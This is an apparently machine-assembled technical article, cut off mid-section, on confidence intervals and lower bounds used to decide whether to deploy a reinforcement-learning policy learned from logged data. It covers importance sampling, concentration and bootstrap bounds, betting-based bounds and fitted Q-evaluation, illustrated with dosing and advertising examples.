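# Confidence intervals and uncertainty estimates in deciding whether to deploy a policy learned from logged data

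## Why a single estimate is not enough to deploy a policy

Batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, is a way to learn a decision rule from a fixed set of past records. A hospital might use old case files to derive a dosing rule, or a company might use its web logs to derive a rule for choosing adverts. Before deploying the new rule, someone has to judge whether it will do at least as well as the current one. A different rule made the choices in the past records, so an estimate of the new rule's performance can be far off. A confidence interval, a range computed around the estimate, is the usual way to gauge how far off the estimate might be.

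### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning deals with problems in which one decision can affect the next. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems in the field's standard terms. At each decision time, a decision-maker observes a *state*, such as a patient's health indicators, and picks an *action*, such as giving or withholding a treatment. The decision-maker then receives a *reward*, a number coded so that higher is better, and the environment moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

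An advertising example from Thomas's *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015) illustrates the remaining terms. The state is a list of ten numbers describing a visitor to a website. There are two actions, one for each of two groups of adverts, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards for one visitor, over at most ten visits, and its *return* is its total reward. Many applications shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ..., but Thomas set γ to 1, so the return is the number of clicks. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it would generate. Showing each group of adverts half the time earns about 0.0027 clicks per visit, or 0.027 per ten-visit trajectory. At least 97 trajectories in 100 therefore contain no click, so estimating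 a policy's value precisely takes a great many trajectories.

### Learning from another policy's records

Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn by acting, observing the result and adjusting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the batch setting as one in which the algorithm receives a static dataset and does not interact with the environment during training. The policy that produced the dataset is the *behaviour policy*, the learned policy proposed for deployment is the *candidate*, and the policy in use today is the *baseline*. In a hospital, the behaviour policy is whatever the doctors did, and it is often also the baseline.

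Deploying a candidate policy just to see how it performs carries risks. In medicine, Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to run a partly trained policy on patients, and they think clinicians would hesitate to run even a fully trained one. Gazi and colleagues also warn of burden and disengagement, because people who receive badly timed health prompts on their phones may remove the app, which ends the experiment for them. In advertising, only money is at stake, and a firm can often afford to try a new policy on a small share of its visitors, but it still wants some reason to expect the policy to do well first.

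An analyst can estimate the behaviour policy's value by averaging the returns in its own log, and the error of that average shrinks as trajectories accumulate. The candidate's value depends on what would have happened under a different policy, and whether the log can settle that depends on how the two policies overlap. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the environment's probabilities for each state, given the previous state and action, and the policy's probabilities for each action, given the state. Changing the policy leaves the environment's probabilities alone, so records made under one policy carry information about another, and an analyst can reweight them by a ratio of action probabilities called the importance weight. But if doctors gave a high dose to 50 patients in 1,000 and the candidate would give it to everyone, the estimate rests on those 50 patients, and if doctors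 never gave the high dose, reweighting can't produce a useful estimate.

Long sequences of decisions make this worse, and Levine and colleagues quantify how much. Suppose a learner receives the correct action for every state in the log and still errs in a fraction ε of such states. One wrong action can lead to states unlike any in the log, where the learner may keep erring until the sequence ends. The best possible bound on its expected mistakes over H decisions therefore grows as H²ε. If the learner could collect fresh data in the states its own policy reaches, the bound would grow only as Hε. With an error rate of 1% and 50 decisions, H²ε is 25 mistakes and Hε is half a mistake.

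The search for a good policy adds its own bias, because a learning algorithm compares many policies and keeps the one that looks best, which favours policies whose estimates happen to be too high. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two policies. Policy A has the highest estimate and policy B a slightly lower one, but B's standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) is much smaller, so A may lead only because its estimate is imprecise.

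### One estimate, two intervals

In a hypothetical dosing problem, the return is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, so a policy's value is its recovery rate. The baseline's recovery rate is 0.58, which is fairly certain because it is based on years of records. An analyst estimates the candidate's rate at 0.62, which would mean four more recoveries per hundred patients, a gain well worth having.

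If the 95% interval around that estimate runs from 0.45 to 0.79, the records are compatible with a policy that gains 21 recoveries per hundred patients and with one that loses 13. Switching policies on this evidence would be risky, so the sensible course is to keep the baseline and look for more data. If the same estimate instead has an interval from 0.60 to 0.64, even the lower end is above the baseline's 0.58, and the case for switching is strong.

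Confidence intervals of 0.45 to 0.79 and 0.60 to 0.64 reflect different amounts of usable data. By the usual normal approximation, the first is about what 31 patients treated under the candidate policy would give, while the second would take roughly 2,260. A log of many thousands of patients can still give an estimate as imprecise as one from those 31 if the doctors seldom chose the treatment the candidate would have chosen.

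In Thomas's advertising example, the current policy earned 0.00432 clicks per visit. From 100,000 logged trajectories, Thomas estimated that the candidate policy would earn 0.00484, an improvement of 12%, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.00447, an improvement of about 3%. Because the visitors came from a simulator trained on a real company's data, Thomas could then run the candidate to check, and it earned about 0.00496. The lower bound understated the gain considerably, but it was high enough to justify the switch.

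*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* compares a learned steroid-dosing policy with clinicians' practice in two hospital databases. In one, the learned policy has an estimated value of 1.94 (interval 1.91 to 1.96), against 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87) for the clinicians. In the other, the estimates are 1.82 (1.78 to 1.85) and 1.71 (1.67 to 1.74). The intervals do not overlap in either database, which is encouraging, but both estimates come from a fitted model of long-run reward. An error in that model could shift a whole interval without widening it.

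### What the 95% refers to

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* restates the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition of a *confidence interval*. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals, over repeated samples, contain the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is.

For a deployment decision only the bottom end matters, since nobody objects to a candidate that turns out better than expected. Hence the one-sided *lower bound*. The user picks a tolerated error probability δ, and the procedure turns the dataset D into a number L(D, δ) such that

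Pr( value of the candidate ≥ L(D, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, this is a 95% lower bound. It is slightly higher than the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% error probability between its two ends. In the dosing example, the lower ends of 0.45 and 0.60 become lower bounds of about 0.48 and 0.603.

In that formula, D is random, while the candidate and its value are fixed. Thomas reports that audiences often missed this, and gives the example of an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound and gets 0.8. The researcher would be wrong to add that the policy's performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because that performance is fixed and either is at least 0.8 or is not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes the same correction for published intervals: any one of them either contains the true value or does not, and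 the 95% describes how often such intervals would contain it over very many studies if every assumption behind them held. Stating the probability that *this* policy is good requires a prior distribution, which is a further assumption about how good such policies tend to be. The mistake is hard to eliminate. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found a 1999 study that gave "likely to reside" in the interval as the correct description of the true mean.

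*Coverage* is how often, over repeated datasets, a procedure's intervals contain the true value. A procedure is *calibrated* if its coverage equals the stated level, and many are not. Thomas tested several by computing 95% lower bounds over a million trials, using samples from a skewed distribution whose long upper tail resembles that of reweighted returns. Two methods with guarantees at any sample size never put the bound above the true mean, so their bounds were lower than 95% confidence required. Bounds from Student's t-test were also too cautious with few samples, but their error rate approached the permitted 5% as the sample grew towards 2,000. A version of the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the estimate varies, had an error rate close to 5%, but above it, over most of the range of sample sizes.

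### Testing after learning and caution during learning

Uncertainty estimates are used at two points. One is after learning, when someone must decide whether to accept the candidate policy. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that a high predicted value is not enough at that point, and that the user needs a lower bound that is correct with a confidence fixed in advance. If the bound meets the required performance, the candidate is deployed. Otherwise the baseline stays in use. Later sections call this check the safety test.

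Uncertainty estimates can also be used inside the learning algorithm. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions both uses and notes that whether to favour high or low estimates depends on the setting. A learner that can experiment should favour actions with high upper bounds, because trying them will correct any over-optimism. A batch learner can't test its estimates this way, so it should err towards low ones. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common ways to do that: keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, or learn deliberately low estimates of future reward.

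The rule that Chernozhukov and colleagues propose is a simple example of such a penalty. It subtracts k times the standard error from each policy's estimate and picks the policy with the highest result. Suppose policy A has an estimate of 0.62 and a standard error of 0.087, while B has 0.61 and 0.01. With k = 1.645, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.59, so the rule selects B. Chernozhukov and colleagues set k high enough for all the penalised estimates to be valid lower bounds simultaneously, so the winner's score is also a valid guarantee. Most penalties inside learning algorithms don't come with a guarantee like this. They usually lead to a better policy, but that policy can still be worse than the baseline. A test after learning can reject a poor policy but cannot improve it.

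### The two costs of error

Someone who decides on uncertain evidence can deploy a policy that is worse than the baseline or reject one that is better. Nearly all methods in this field are designed to limit the probability of deploying a worse policy to δ and, within that limit, to reject as few better ones as possible. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) make this order of priority explicit in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*. Their algorithms may abstain, and an algorithm is valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it either abstains or gives a correct answer. They judge its quality by how much data it needs before it stops abstaining.

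The order reflects that one mistake is usually easier to repair than the other. A rejected candidate can be reconsidered next year, when there may be more data, but harm to patients from a bad policy can't be undone so easily. The baseline also has a track record. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) argues that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without quantified confidence that it improves on current practice, and advises abstaining wherever the log gives the candidate poor support.

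Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, use an upper bound on loss to limit the risk of adopting a recommended action. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the safe default has loss C, and a decision-maker adopts the recommended action only when an upper bound on its loss, valid with probability 1 − α, is no more than C. The loss is then at most C unless the bound fails, which happens with probability at most α and leads to a loss of at most 1. The expected loss is therefore no more than C + α(1 − C). In the dosing example, the baseline has a loss of 0.42, so with α = 0.05 the rule can add at most 0.05 × 0.58, or 0.029, to the expected loss. Averaged over possible datasets, the hospital gives up at most about three recoveries per hundred patients, however bad the candidate policies are.

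The test has no such limit on how often it rejects better policies, and with little data it rejects them most of the time. With information equivalent to 400 patients, an estimate must reach about 0.62 to clear the baseline of 0.58 at 95% confidence. A candidate whose true value is 0.62 will get a lower estimate about half the time, so the test rejects it about half the time. With information equivalent to 31 patients, the test rejects that candidate nearly nine times in ten. Reducing the rejection rate to one in five takes information equivalent to about 900 patients. Thomas gives the extreme case of an algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found", which is perfectly safe but useless.

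These rejections also affect how much to trust the policies that pass. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are slightly worse than a baseline of 0.58 and the other 100 are truly worth 0.62, a 95% lower bound lets through up to 45 of the 900. With an effective sample size of 31 patients per test, about 12 of the 100 better policies also pass. About 45 of the 57 deployed policies would then be worse than the baseline, even though each test kept its error rate at or below 5%. The harm would be modest, because policies far below the baseline pass much less than 5% of the time, but a user who took "95%" to be the share of deployed policies that are improvements would be badly mistaken.

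There is a serious case against giving one error such priority. Andrews and Chen acknowledge that in classical decision theory, which picks the action with the best expected consequences, the best decision rarely depends on a confidence interval. A hospital that trusted the estimate of 0.62 and weighed gains and losses equally would switch even with an interval of 0.45 to 0.79. Where current practice is killing patients, refusing a better treatment also does harm. The lower bound is useful when losses matter more than gains or when the estimate is suspect, as it usually is if the policy was chosen for having the highest estimate among many. A hospital with a poor baseline has good reason to choose a δ larger than 0.05.

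Refusing to deploy a policy does not have to end the search for a better one. Bastani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the learning algorithm, showing that a better policy exists takes less data than finding one. A hospital could therefore learn that a larger study is worth paying for before it has a policy fit to deploy.

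## Lower bounds from reweighted trajectories

A lower bound on a candidate's value has to be calculated from returns logged under the behaviour policy. Importance sampling multiplies each of these returns by a weight, which is large for trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the behaviour policy did. The average of the weighted returns estimates the candidate's value, and an inequality from probability theory turns that average into a lower bound. However, a few trajectories can receive almost all the weight.

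### The importance-weighted return

Let β be the behaviour policy, π the candidate and G(τ) the return of a trajectory τ. The candidate's value is the sum of G(τ) over all possible trajectories, each multiplied by its probability under π. Multiplying and dividing every term by the trajectory's probability under β changes nothing:

value of π = Σ Pr(τ | π) G(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | β) × [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | β)] × G(τ).

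The last sum is an average over trajectories that β generates, and the log is a sample of those. The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight w(τ), and w(τ)G(τ) is the *importance-weighted return*. Its expected value under β equals the candidate's value, which makes it an *unbiased* estimate, and the average over the whole log is unbiased too. The environment's probabilities appear above and below the line and cancel, leaving a product over the H decisions:

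w(τ) = [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × ... × [π(a_H|s_H) / β(a_H|s_H)].

An analyst who knows both policies can therefore compute the weight without any model of how patients respond to treatment.

Suppose doctors gave a high dose with probability 0.05, and 50 of 1,000 patients received it. The candidate policy would give it to everyone. Each of the 50 has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and the other 950 have a weight of 0. If 35 of the 50 recovered, the estimated recovery rate under the candidate policy is 35 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.70.

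The derivation requires β to give positive probability to every trajectory that π can produce. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that a behaviour policy that randomises over all actions meets this condition for any candidate. Doctors, however, rarely randomise over all actions. Thomas proves that if returns are never negative and β can't produce some of π's trajectories, the estimate is too low on average, because those trajectories contribute nothing to it. A lower bound built on the estimate is then still valid, but it may be very loose.

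### Variance and effective sample size

An estimate can be right on average and still be badly wrong on most logs. Thomas showed how skewed weighted returns can be using a gridworld, a small simulated maze with four possible moves and up to 100 steps. The behaviour policy moved at random, and the candidate was much better, with a true value of 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted returns from 500,000 trajectories also averaged 0.900, but about 71% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68. The largest possible weighted return was about 9 × 10⁵⁹, for a trajectory made up entirely of moves the candidate strongly favoured.

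The weights have an expected value of 1, so their variance is E[w²] − 1, which is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' trajectory distributions. It grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose β picks each of two actions with probability 0.5 and π picks one of them with probability 0.9. Then E[w²] is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64 for a single decision and 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800, for 20 such decisions. With continuous actions the variance can be infinite, and *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that this happens even with normal distributions. If both policies draw a dose from normal distributions with the same mean, the weights have infinite variance when the candidate's distribution has at least twice the variance of the behaviour policy's.

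The *effective sample size* expresses the loss in trajectories:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the dosing example, the effective sample size is (50 × 20)² / (50 × 20²) = 50, the number of patients who received the high dose. For a large log of n trajectories, it is roughly n / E[w²], so 100,000 trajectories of the 20-decision problem carry about as much information as five collected by running the candidate policy.

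This figure can be far too high because it uses only the weights in the log. For one pair of gridworld policies, Thomas identified a trajectory that the candidate would follow half the time but that had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the behaviour policy. That trajectory accounted for more than half of the candidate's value, but in practice it would never appear in a log. After four million trajectories, the estimates had still moved little towards the true value of 0.97, and nobody could have detected the missing trajectory from the logged weights.

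### Per-decision and self-normalised weights

Two common variants reduce the variance. *Per-decision* importance sampling weights each reward separately, using only the decisions made up to that point:

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ × (product of the action-probability ratios for steps 1 to t).

This estimate is still unbiased, because later actions cannot affect earlier rewards. In the gridworld it shrank the range of the observed estimates from 0–68 to about 0.8–1.6. It has no effect if the only reward comes at the end, as when the return is whether a patient recovers. It can also make a guaranteed lower bound worse, because a large weight on a negative reward could push an estimate down to −10⁵⁸. Thomas therefore subtracts the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting and adds the total back afterwards. That keeps every estimate non-negative but loses most of the reduction in variance, with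 the largest observed estimate rising again to 60.

*Self-normalised* importance sampling, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights and not by the number of trajectories:

Σ w(τ)G(τ) / Σ w(τ).

The result always lies between the smallest and largest logged return, and its error is often much smaller, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which is an unbiased estimate of the *behaviour* policy's value. As trajectories accumulate, the estimate moves from the behaviour policy's value towards the candidate's, and it converges on the candidate's if the log supports the candidate's actions.

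### Four bounds with a guarantee

Let X₁, ..., Xₙ be the weighted returns, X̄ their average, V their sample variance and b the largest value they could possibly take. All four bounds below hold at any sample size, without assuming a normal distribution. *Hoeffding's* bound uses only the average and the range:

X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The *empirical Bernstein* bound also uses the sample variance:

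X̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range b now appears in a term that shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in Hoeffding's bound. In the dosing example, where b is 20 and δ is 0.05, the estimate is 0.70, Hoeffding's lower bound is −0.07, and the empirical Bernstein lower bound is 0.21.

*Anderson's* bound does not use b. It allows for the sample having too many high values, by a share of up to √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ). For returns that are never negative, this means setting that share of the observations to zero, starting with the largest, and then taking the mean. In the dosing example the share is 4.3%, and only 3.5% of the observations are above zero, so the bound is 0.

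In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) combine the two ideas. They replace every weighted return above a cut-off c with c, then apply the empirical Bernstein bound with c in place of b. Lowering some values can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true one. If c is too high, the range term dominates again, and if it is too low, truncation lowers the estimate too much. They choose c on one twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest, because the guarantee fails if the same data determine both. Thomas contrasts this with an earlier method whose bound was only approximate because it used the fifth-largest weight in the data as its cut-off.

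The truncated bound also requires non-negative returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if rewards can be negative, the analyst must first shift the returns by a known lower limit. The survey calls the result "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error".

Thomas and colleagues compared the four bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They logged 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest observed was about 316. The largest possible value was about 10^9.4, although the negative bounds they reported correspond to about 10^9.2.

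| Bound | What it requires | Effect of extreme values | 95% lower bound in mountain car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent trajectories, known range | Proportional to b/√n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Independent trajectories, known common range | Proportional to b/n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Independent trajectories from a single behaviour policy, known minimum | Depends on the largest value seen | 0.055 |
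| Truncated | Independent trajectories, non-negative returns, cut-off fixed on other data | Proportional to c/n | 0.154 |

Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the two negative bounds are uninformative. With 100,000 trajectories, Anderson's bound sets the largest 0.43% of the weighted returns to zero, which cut the average from 0.191 to 0.055. About 430 trajectories therefore supplied some 70% of the estimate. The best cut-off for the truncated bound was around 100, where the range term lowers the bound by only about 0.009.

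### Student's t and the bootstrap

The guaranteed bounds allow for almost any distribution, which makes them wide. Student's t bound assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution, an assumption that the central limit theorem justifies for large samples. With s as the sample standard deviation, the bound is

X̄ − t × s/√n,

where t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. In the dosing example this gives 0.51, more than twice the empirical Bernstein bound of 0.21.

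The bootstrap uses the data to estimate the distribution of the average weighted return. The analyst draws n weighted returns at random from the log, with replacement, computes their average, and repeats this about 2,000 times. The lower bound is roughly the value that 95% of those averages exceed. The usual version, called BCa, adjusts that percentile for bias and skewness.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) reports an earlier, shorter version of Thomas's test of error rates, using samples from a gamma distribution. As in the longer test, the t bound was too conservative in small samples, but the bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5% rather than slightly above it.

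The t bound was cautious because the average and the standard deviation of a skewed sample are correlated. A sample that includes very large values has a high average, which might push the lower bound above the true mean, but it also has a high standard deviation, which lowers the bound. The same correlation makes upper bounds fail too often. A sample without large values has both a low average and a low standard deviation, so its upper bound can easily fall below the true mean.

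That gamma distribution is much less skewed than weighted returns can be. The largest of 2,000 draws from it is typically about five times the mean, while the largest weighted return in mountain car was more than 1,600 times the mean. The test shows that the bootstrap copes with moderate skewness, but gives little evidence of how it performs on logs in which a few hundred trajectories out of 100,000 dominate. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on these approximate bounds "semi-safe". They defend the bootstrap by pointing to its routine use in medical research, where the data are usually much less skewed.

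### A narrow interval around a wrong estimate

Suppose the behaviour policy in a log chose between two actions with probability 0.5 each, at each of 20 steps. The candidate is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. On average, one logged trajectory in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 agrees with the candidate at all 20 steps. Such a trajectory has a weight of 1,048,576, and every other trajectory has a weight of 0.

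A log of 10,000 trajectories has a 99% chance of containing no match. Every weighted return is then 0, so the estimate and the sample variance are both 0, and the t interval runs from 0 to 0. The bootstrap gives the same interval because it can only resample zeros. If the candidate's true value is 0.9, the "95%" interval contains it less than 1% of the time. The true standard error of the estimate is about 9.2, even though the value lies between 0 and 1, but the sample has no variation from which to estimate it.

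The range term in the empirical Bernstein bound exists to cover this case. Even with a sample variance of zero, it puts the 95% lower bound at about −903 and the corresponding upper bound at about 903. These bounds are valid but too wide to be useful. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) derives confidence intervals for a variance, which an analyst might use to account for error in the t interval's variance estimate. Those intervals also depend on the known range, which here is over a million.

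The t interval's error is harmless when the interval serves as a lower bound on non-negative returns, because every policy is worth at least 0. The candidate fails the safety test and the baseline stays in use, so the worst outcome is a missed improvement. A single lucky match doesn't push the bound too high either. If the matching trajectory has a return of 0.9, the estimate and its standard error both rise to 94, and the t lower bound is about −61. The bound would exceed the true value only if the log had at least three matches, which happens in about one in seven million logs.

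The same arithmetic can make an upper bound on costs dangerously low. Suppose each trajectory has a cost of 1 if the patient suffers a serious complication and 0 otherwise, and the candidate policy would cause complications in 30% of patients. In 99% of logs, the estimated complication rate and its upper bound are both 0, so the policy appears perfectly safe, with no visible uncertainty. Coding each complication as a return of −1 leads to the same mistake, because the lower bound is then 0, the best possible return.

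The analyst can fix this by turning costs into non-negative returns *before* weighting, as Thomas recommends for upper bounds. The analyst gives each patient a return of 1 minus the cost, computes a lower bound on the expected return, and subtracts that bound from 1 to get an upper bound on the complication rate. When no trajectory matches, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1, which is correct but uninformative.

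Self-normalising removes this protection. The ordinary estimate treats the missing trajectories as having a return of zero, whereas the self-normalised estimate spreads their weight over the logged trajectories, which amounts to assuming that the missing ones would have earned about the same return.

If the candidate is deterministic and no logged trajectory matches it, the self-normalised estimate is 0/0, so the analyst can see that there is a problem. With a slightly random candidate, the estimate can be defined but badly wrong. Suppose the candidate gives a high dose with probability 0.99 at each of the 20 steps, and a patient is harmed only by 20 high doses in a row. The return is 0 for a harmed patient and 1 for any other. The candidate would harm 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of its patients, so its true value is 0.18. But 99% of logs contain no patient who received 20 high doses. In those logs every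 return is 1, so the self-normalised estimate, the estimate from every bootstrap resample and the lower bound are all 1.

A sensible check is whether the average weight is close to 1. In about 82% of logs, it would be below 0.1, a clear warning. In another 16%, a single patient with 19 high doses would bring the average to around 0.9, but the estimate would be just as wrong.

Thomas found a milder form of this failure in the gridworld. When there were few trajectories and the candidate was worse than the behaviour policy, bootstrap lower bounds on a self-normalised estimate exceeded the candidate's true value far more than 5% of the time. In one comparison, the behaviour policy was worth 0.97 and the candidate 0.90, and the average lower bound was above 0.90. Thomas argued that this was tolerable because the bounds rarely exceeded the behaviour policy's value, so they would seldom lead anyone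 to conclude that the candidate was better. That argument holds if the behaviour policy is also the baseline. But if the log came from a better policy than the one now in use, such as a specialist clinic's, a candidate could pass the test because of the specialists' results.

*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) also links coverage to bias, in experiments with single decisions that compare the self-normalised estimate with a smoothed version of it. The bootstrap intervals are biased, so their coverage depends strongly on how accurate the estimate is. The smoothed version is more accurate, but its intervals have somewhat lower coverage.

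### Estimating the behaviour policy

Importance weights require the behaviour policy's probabilities. A company that randomises its adverts can record these, but a hospital has to estimate them from the log, assuming that the log records the information the doctors acted on. Statisticians have known for decades that using estimated probabilities can give a more precise result than using the true ones.

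The dosing example shows why. Suppose that by chance 60 patients received the high dose instead of the expected 50, and that 70% of them (42) recovered. With the true probability of 0.05, the estimate is 42 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.84, which is too high only because more patients than expected received the dose. The high dose's frequency in the log is 0.06, and weighting by 1/0.06 gives 0.70. Using the estimated probability removes the error caused by chance variation in how often doctors chose the dose, and leaves only the randomness in whether patients recovered. With 50 patients on the high dose, the standard error falls from about 0.12 to 0.065.

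Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain this effect in general in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. For a single decision, they prove that using estimated probabilities is algebraically the same as predicting each action's reward from the log and then adding a weighted correction for the prediction errors. This *doubly robust* estimate typically has lower variance because the large weights multiply only the errors. They also show that letting the estimated probabilities depend on information the behaviour policy ignored can help. For example, if doctors randomised without looking at age, but age affects recovery, estimating the dose probability separately by age corrects for chance differences in age between the treatment groups.

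For sequences of decisions, Zhou and colleagues describe the effect geometrically. Estimating the behaviour policy projects the weighted return onto a smaller space, which removes variation that comes from chance in the logged actions. Estimating each action's probability from a longer history removes more of this variation, so the variance in large samples falls further.

Estimating from history introduces bias in small samples. The variance shrinks as 1/n, and the upper bound that Zhou and colleagues prove on the remaining error shrinks faster, as 1/n^1.5. But that bound contains a factor C²ᵀ, where T is the number of steps and C is the largest ratio between the candidate's and the behaviour policy's action probabilities. With C = 2 and T = 20 the factor is about 10¹², so the theory may guarantee a gain only for very large samples. In their simulations of CartPole, a task of balancing a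 pole on a moving cart, estimating from history generally reduced the error of per-decision importance sampling in large samples and increased its bias.

The four guaranteed bounds require unbiased weighted returns that are independent of one another. Estimated probabilities violate both conditions, even when they reduce the error, because every weight then depends on the whole log. They can also remove the protection against missing trajectories. In the dosing example, using the log's own frequency gives an estimate of 42/60, the same as the self-normalised estimate. An analyst who wants a guarantee should use the known probabilities or estimate them on separate data, in which case the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

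### Tighter bounds from betting

The most useful recent improvement keeps the guarantee and gets much closer to the t bound. It treats each possible value m of the mean as a hypothesis and imagines a gambler betting against it. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fixed fraction ν of it on every observation, so that each weighted return X multiplies the wealth by

1 + ν (X/m − 1).

If the true mean is m, this factor averages 1, so the gambler's expected profit is zero. By Markov's inequality, the probability of finishing with wealth of at least 1/δ is no more than δ. With δ = 0.05, the analyst rules out every m against which the gambler ends with 20 or more, and the lower bound is the smallest m not ruled out.

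In the dosing example, 35 patients have X = 20 and 965 have X = 0. With a stake of 1%, fixed before looking at the data, the wealth falls below 20 at m = 0.447, so the betting bound is about 0.45. Empirical Bernstein gives 0.21, and Student's t, which has no guarantee, gives 0.51. A stake of 2% gives a similar betting bound of 0.43. The calculation doesn't need the largest possible weight, because it uses only the fact that X is never negative.

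*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) was an early use of betting to evaluate policies from logged data. Its intervals were tight in experiments, but it had no theory of how wide they would be. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, supplied a theory of interval width for bounded data and a fixed sample size. They noticed that a gambler with a fixed stake can pass the target wealth and then lose it. Their method recalculates each stake from the wealth still needed and the number of observations left, and stops betting once it reaches the target. Applying this to Hoeffding's inequality never widens the interval and sometimes narrows it. The intervals from their full method approach the theoretically optimal width as the sample grows.

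Betting bounds for bounded data can handle weighted returns if the analyst first divides them by the largest possible weight. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does this with weighted data to test causal claims about the inner workings of neural networks. The width of Hoeffding's interval is proportional to the largest weight, while a betting interval adapts to the observed variance and can be much narrower if that variance is small. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses a betting bound in policy improvement and averages the gambler's wealth over several stakes, so that the result does not depend on a single stake. The betting bound replaces empirical Bernstein in the paper's guarantee that the estimated improvement is a true lower bound. The paper's other guarantees, which need a two-sided interval, still use empirical Bernstein.

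Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, explain why a bound should not depend on the largest possible weight. In their example, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 and to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights for treated patients are 5, but the largest possible weight is 1,000, and a bound proportional to it would be far too wide. Their intervals depend instead on the observed variance, and the largest weight can be unknown or even infinite.

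The intervals from Waudby-Smith and colleagues also remain valid however often the analyst checks them. An ordinary 95% bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If a hospital finds its bound just short of the baseline, collects another month of data and tests again, its chance of error over the two attempts is more than 5%. Waudby-Smith and colleagues instead construct a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. The hospital can therefore check every month and deploy the candidate as soon as the lower bound exceeds the baseline.

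Other work changes the estimate to reduce the effect of large weights. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) compresses large weighted rewards with a logarithm and derives a tight bound for the resulting estimate, provided that all rewards have the same sign. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) allows unbounded rewards and even infinite variance, but the analyst has to assume a limit on the average of the weighted rewards after each is raised to some power between 1 and 2.

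Both of these methods, like the confidence sequences, are for contextual bandits, where each person receives a single decision. *Logarithmic Smoothing* left the extension to sequences of decisions for future work. The basic betting bound applies to whole trajectories, since it needs only independent, non-negative weighted returns, but it can't compensate for trajectories missing from the log. In the 20-step example with no match, every weighted return is 0, so the lower bound is 0.

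## Intervals from learned value functions and models

If doctors chose at random between two treatments at each of 20 decisions, a log of 10,000 patients would probably contain nobody whose treatments all matched the candidate policy's choices. But at any one decision, about half of the patients would have received the treatment the policy selects. A learned value function or a model of the environment can combine these partial matches. The intervals are often much narrower than those from importance weights, but the learned functions introduce a bias that the intervals may not account for.

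### Fitted Q-evaluation

A policy's *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, study *fitted Q-evaluation*, which estimates the candidate's Q-function backwards from the last decision:

1. For the last decision, fit a regression that predicts the reward from the state and the action.
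2. For the decision before it, give each logged row a target, which is its reward plus the predicted value of its next state. That value is the average prediction over the actions the candidate might take there, Σ π(a′|s′) Q̂(s′, a′).
3. Fit a regression to those targets, and repeat back to the first decision.
4. Average the first-decision predictions over the starting states and the candidate's first actions.

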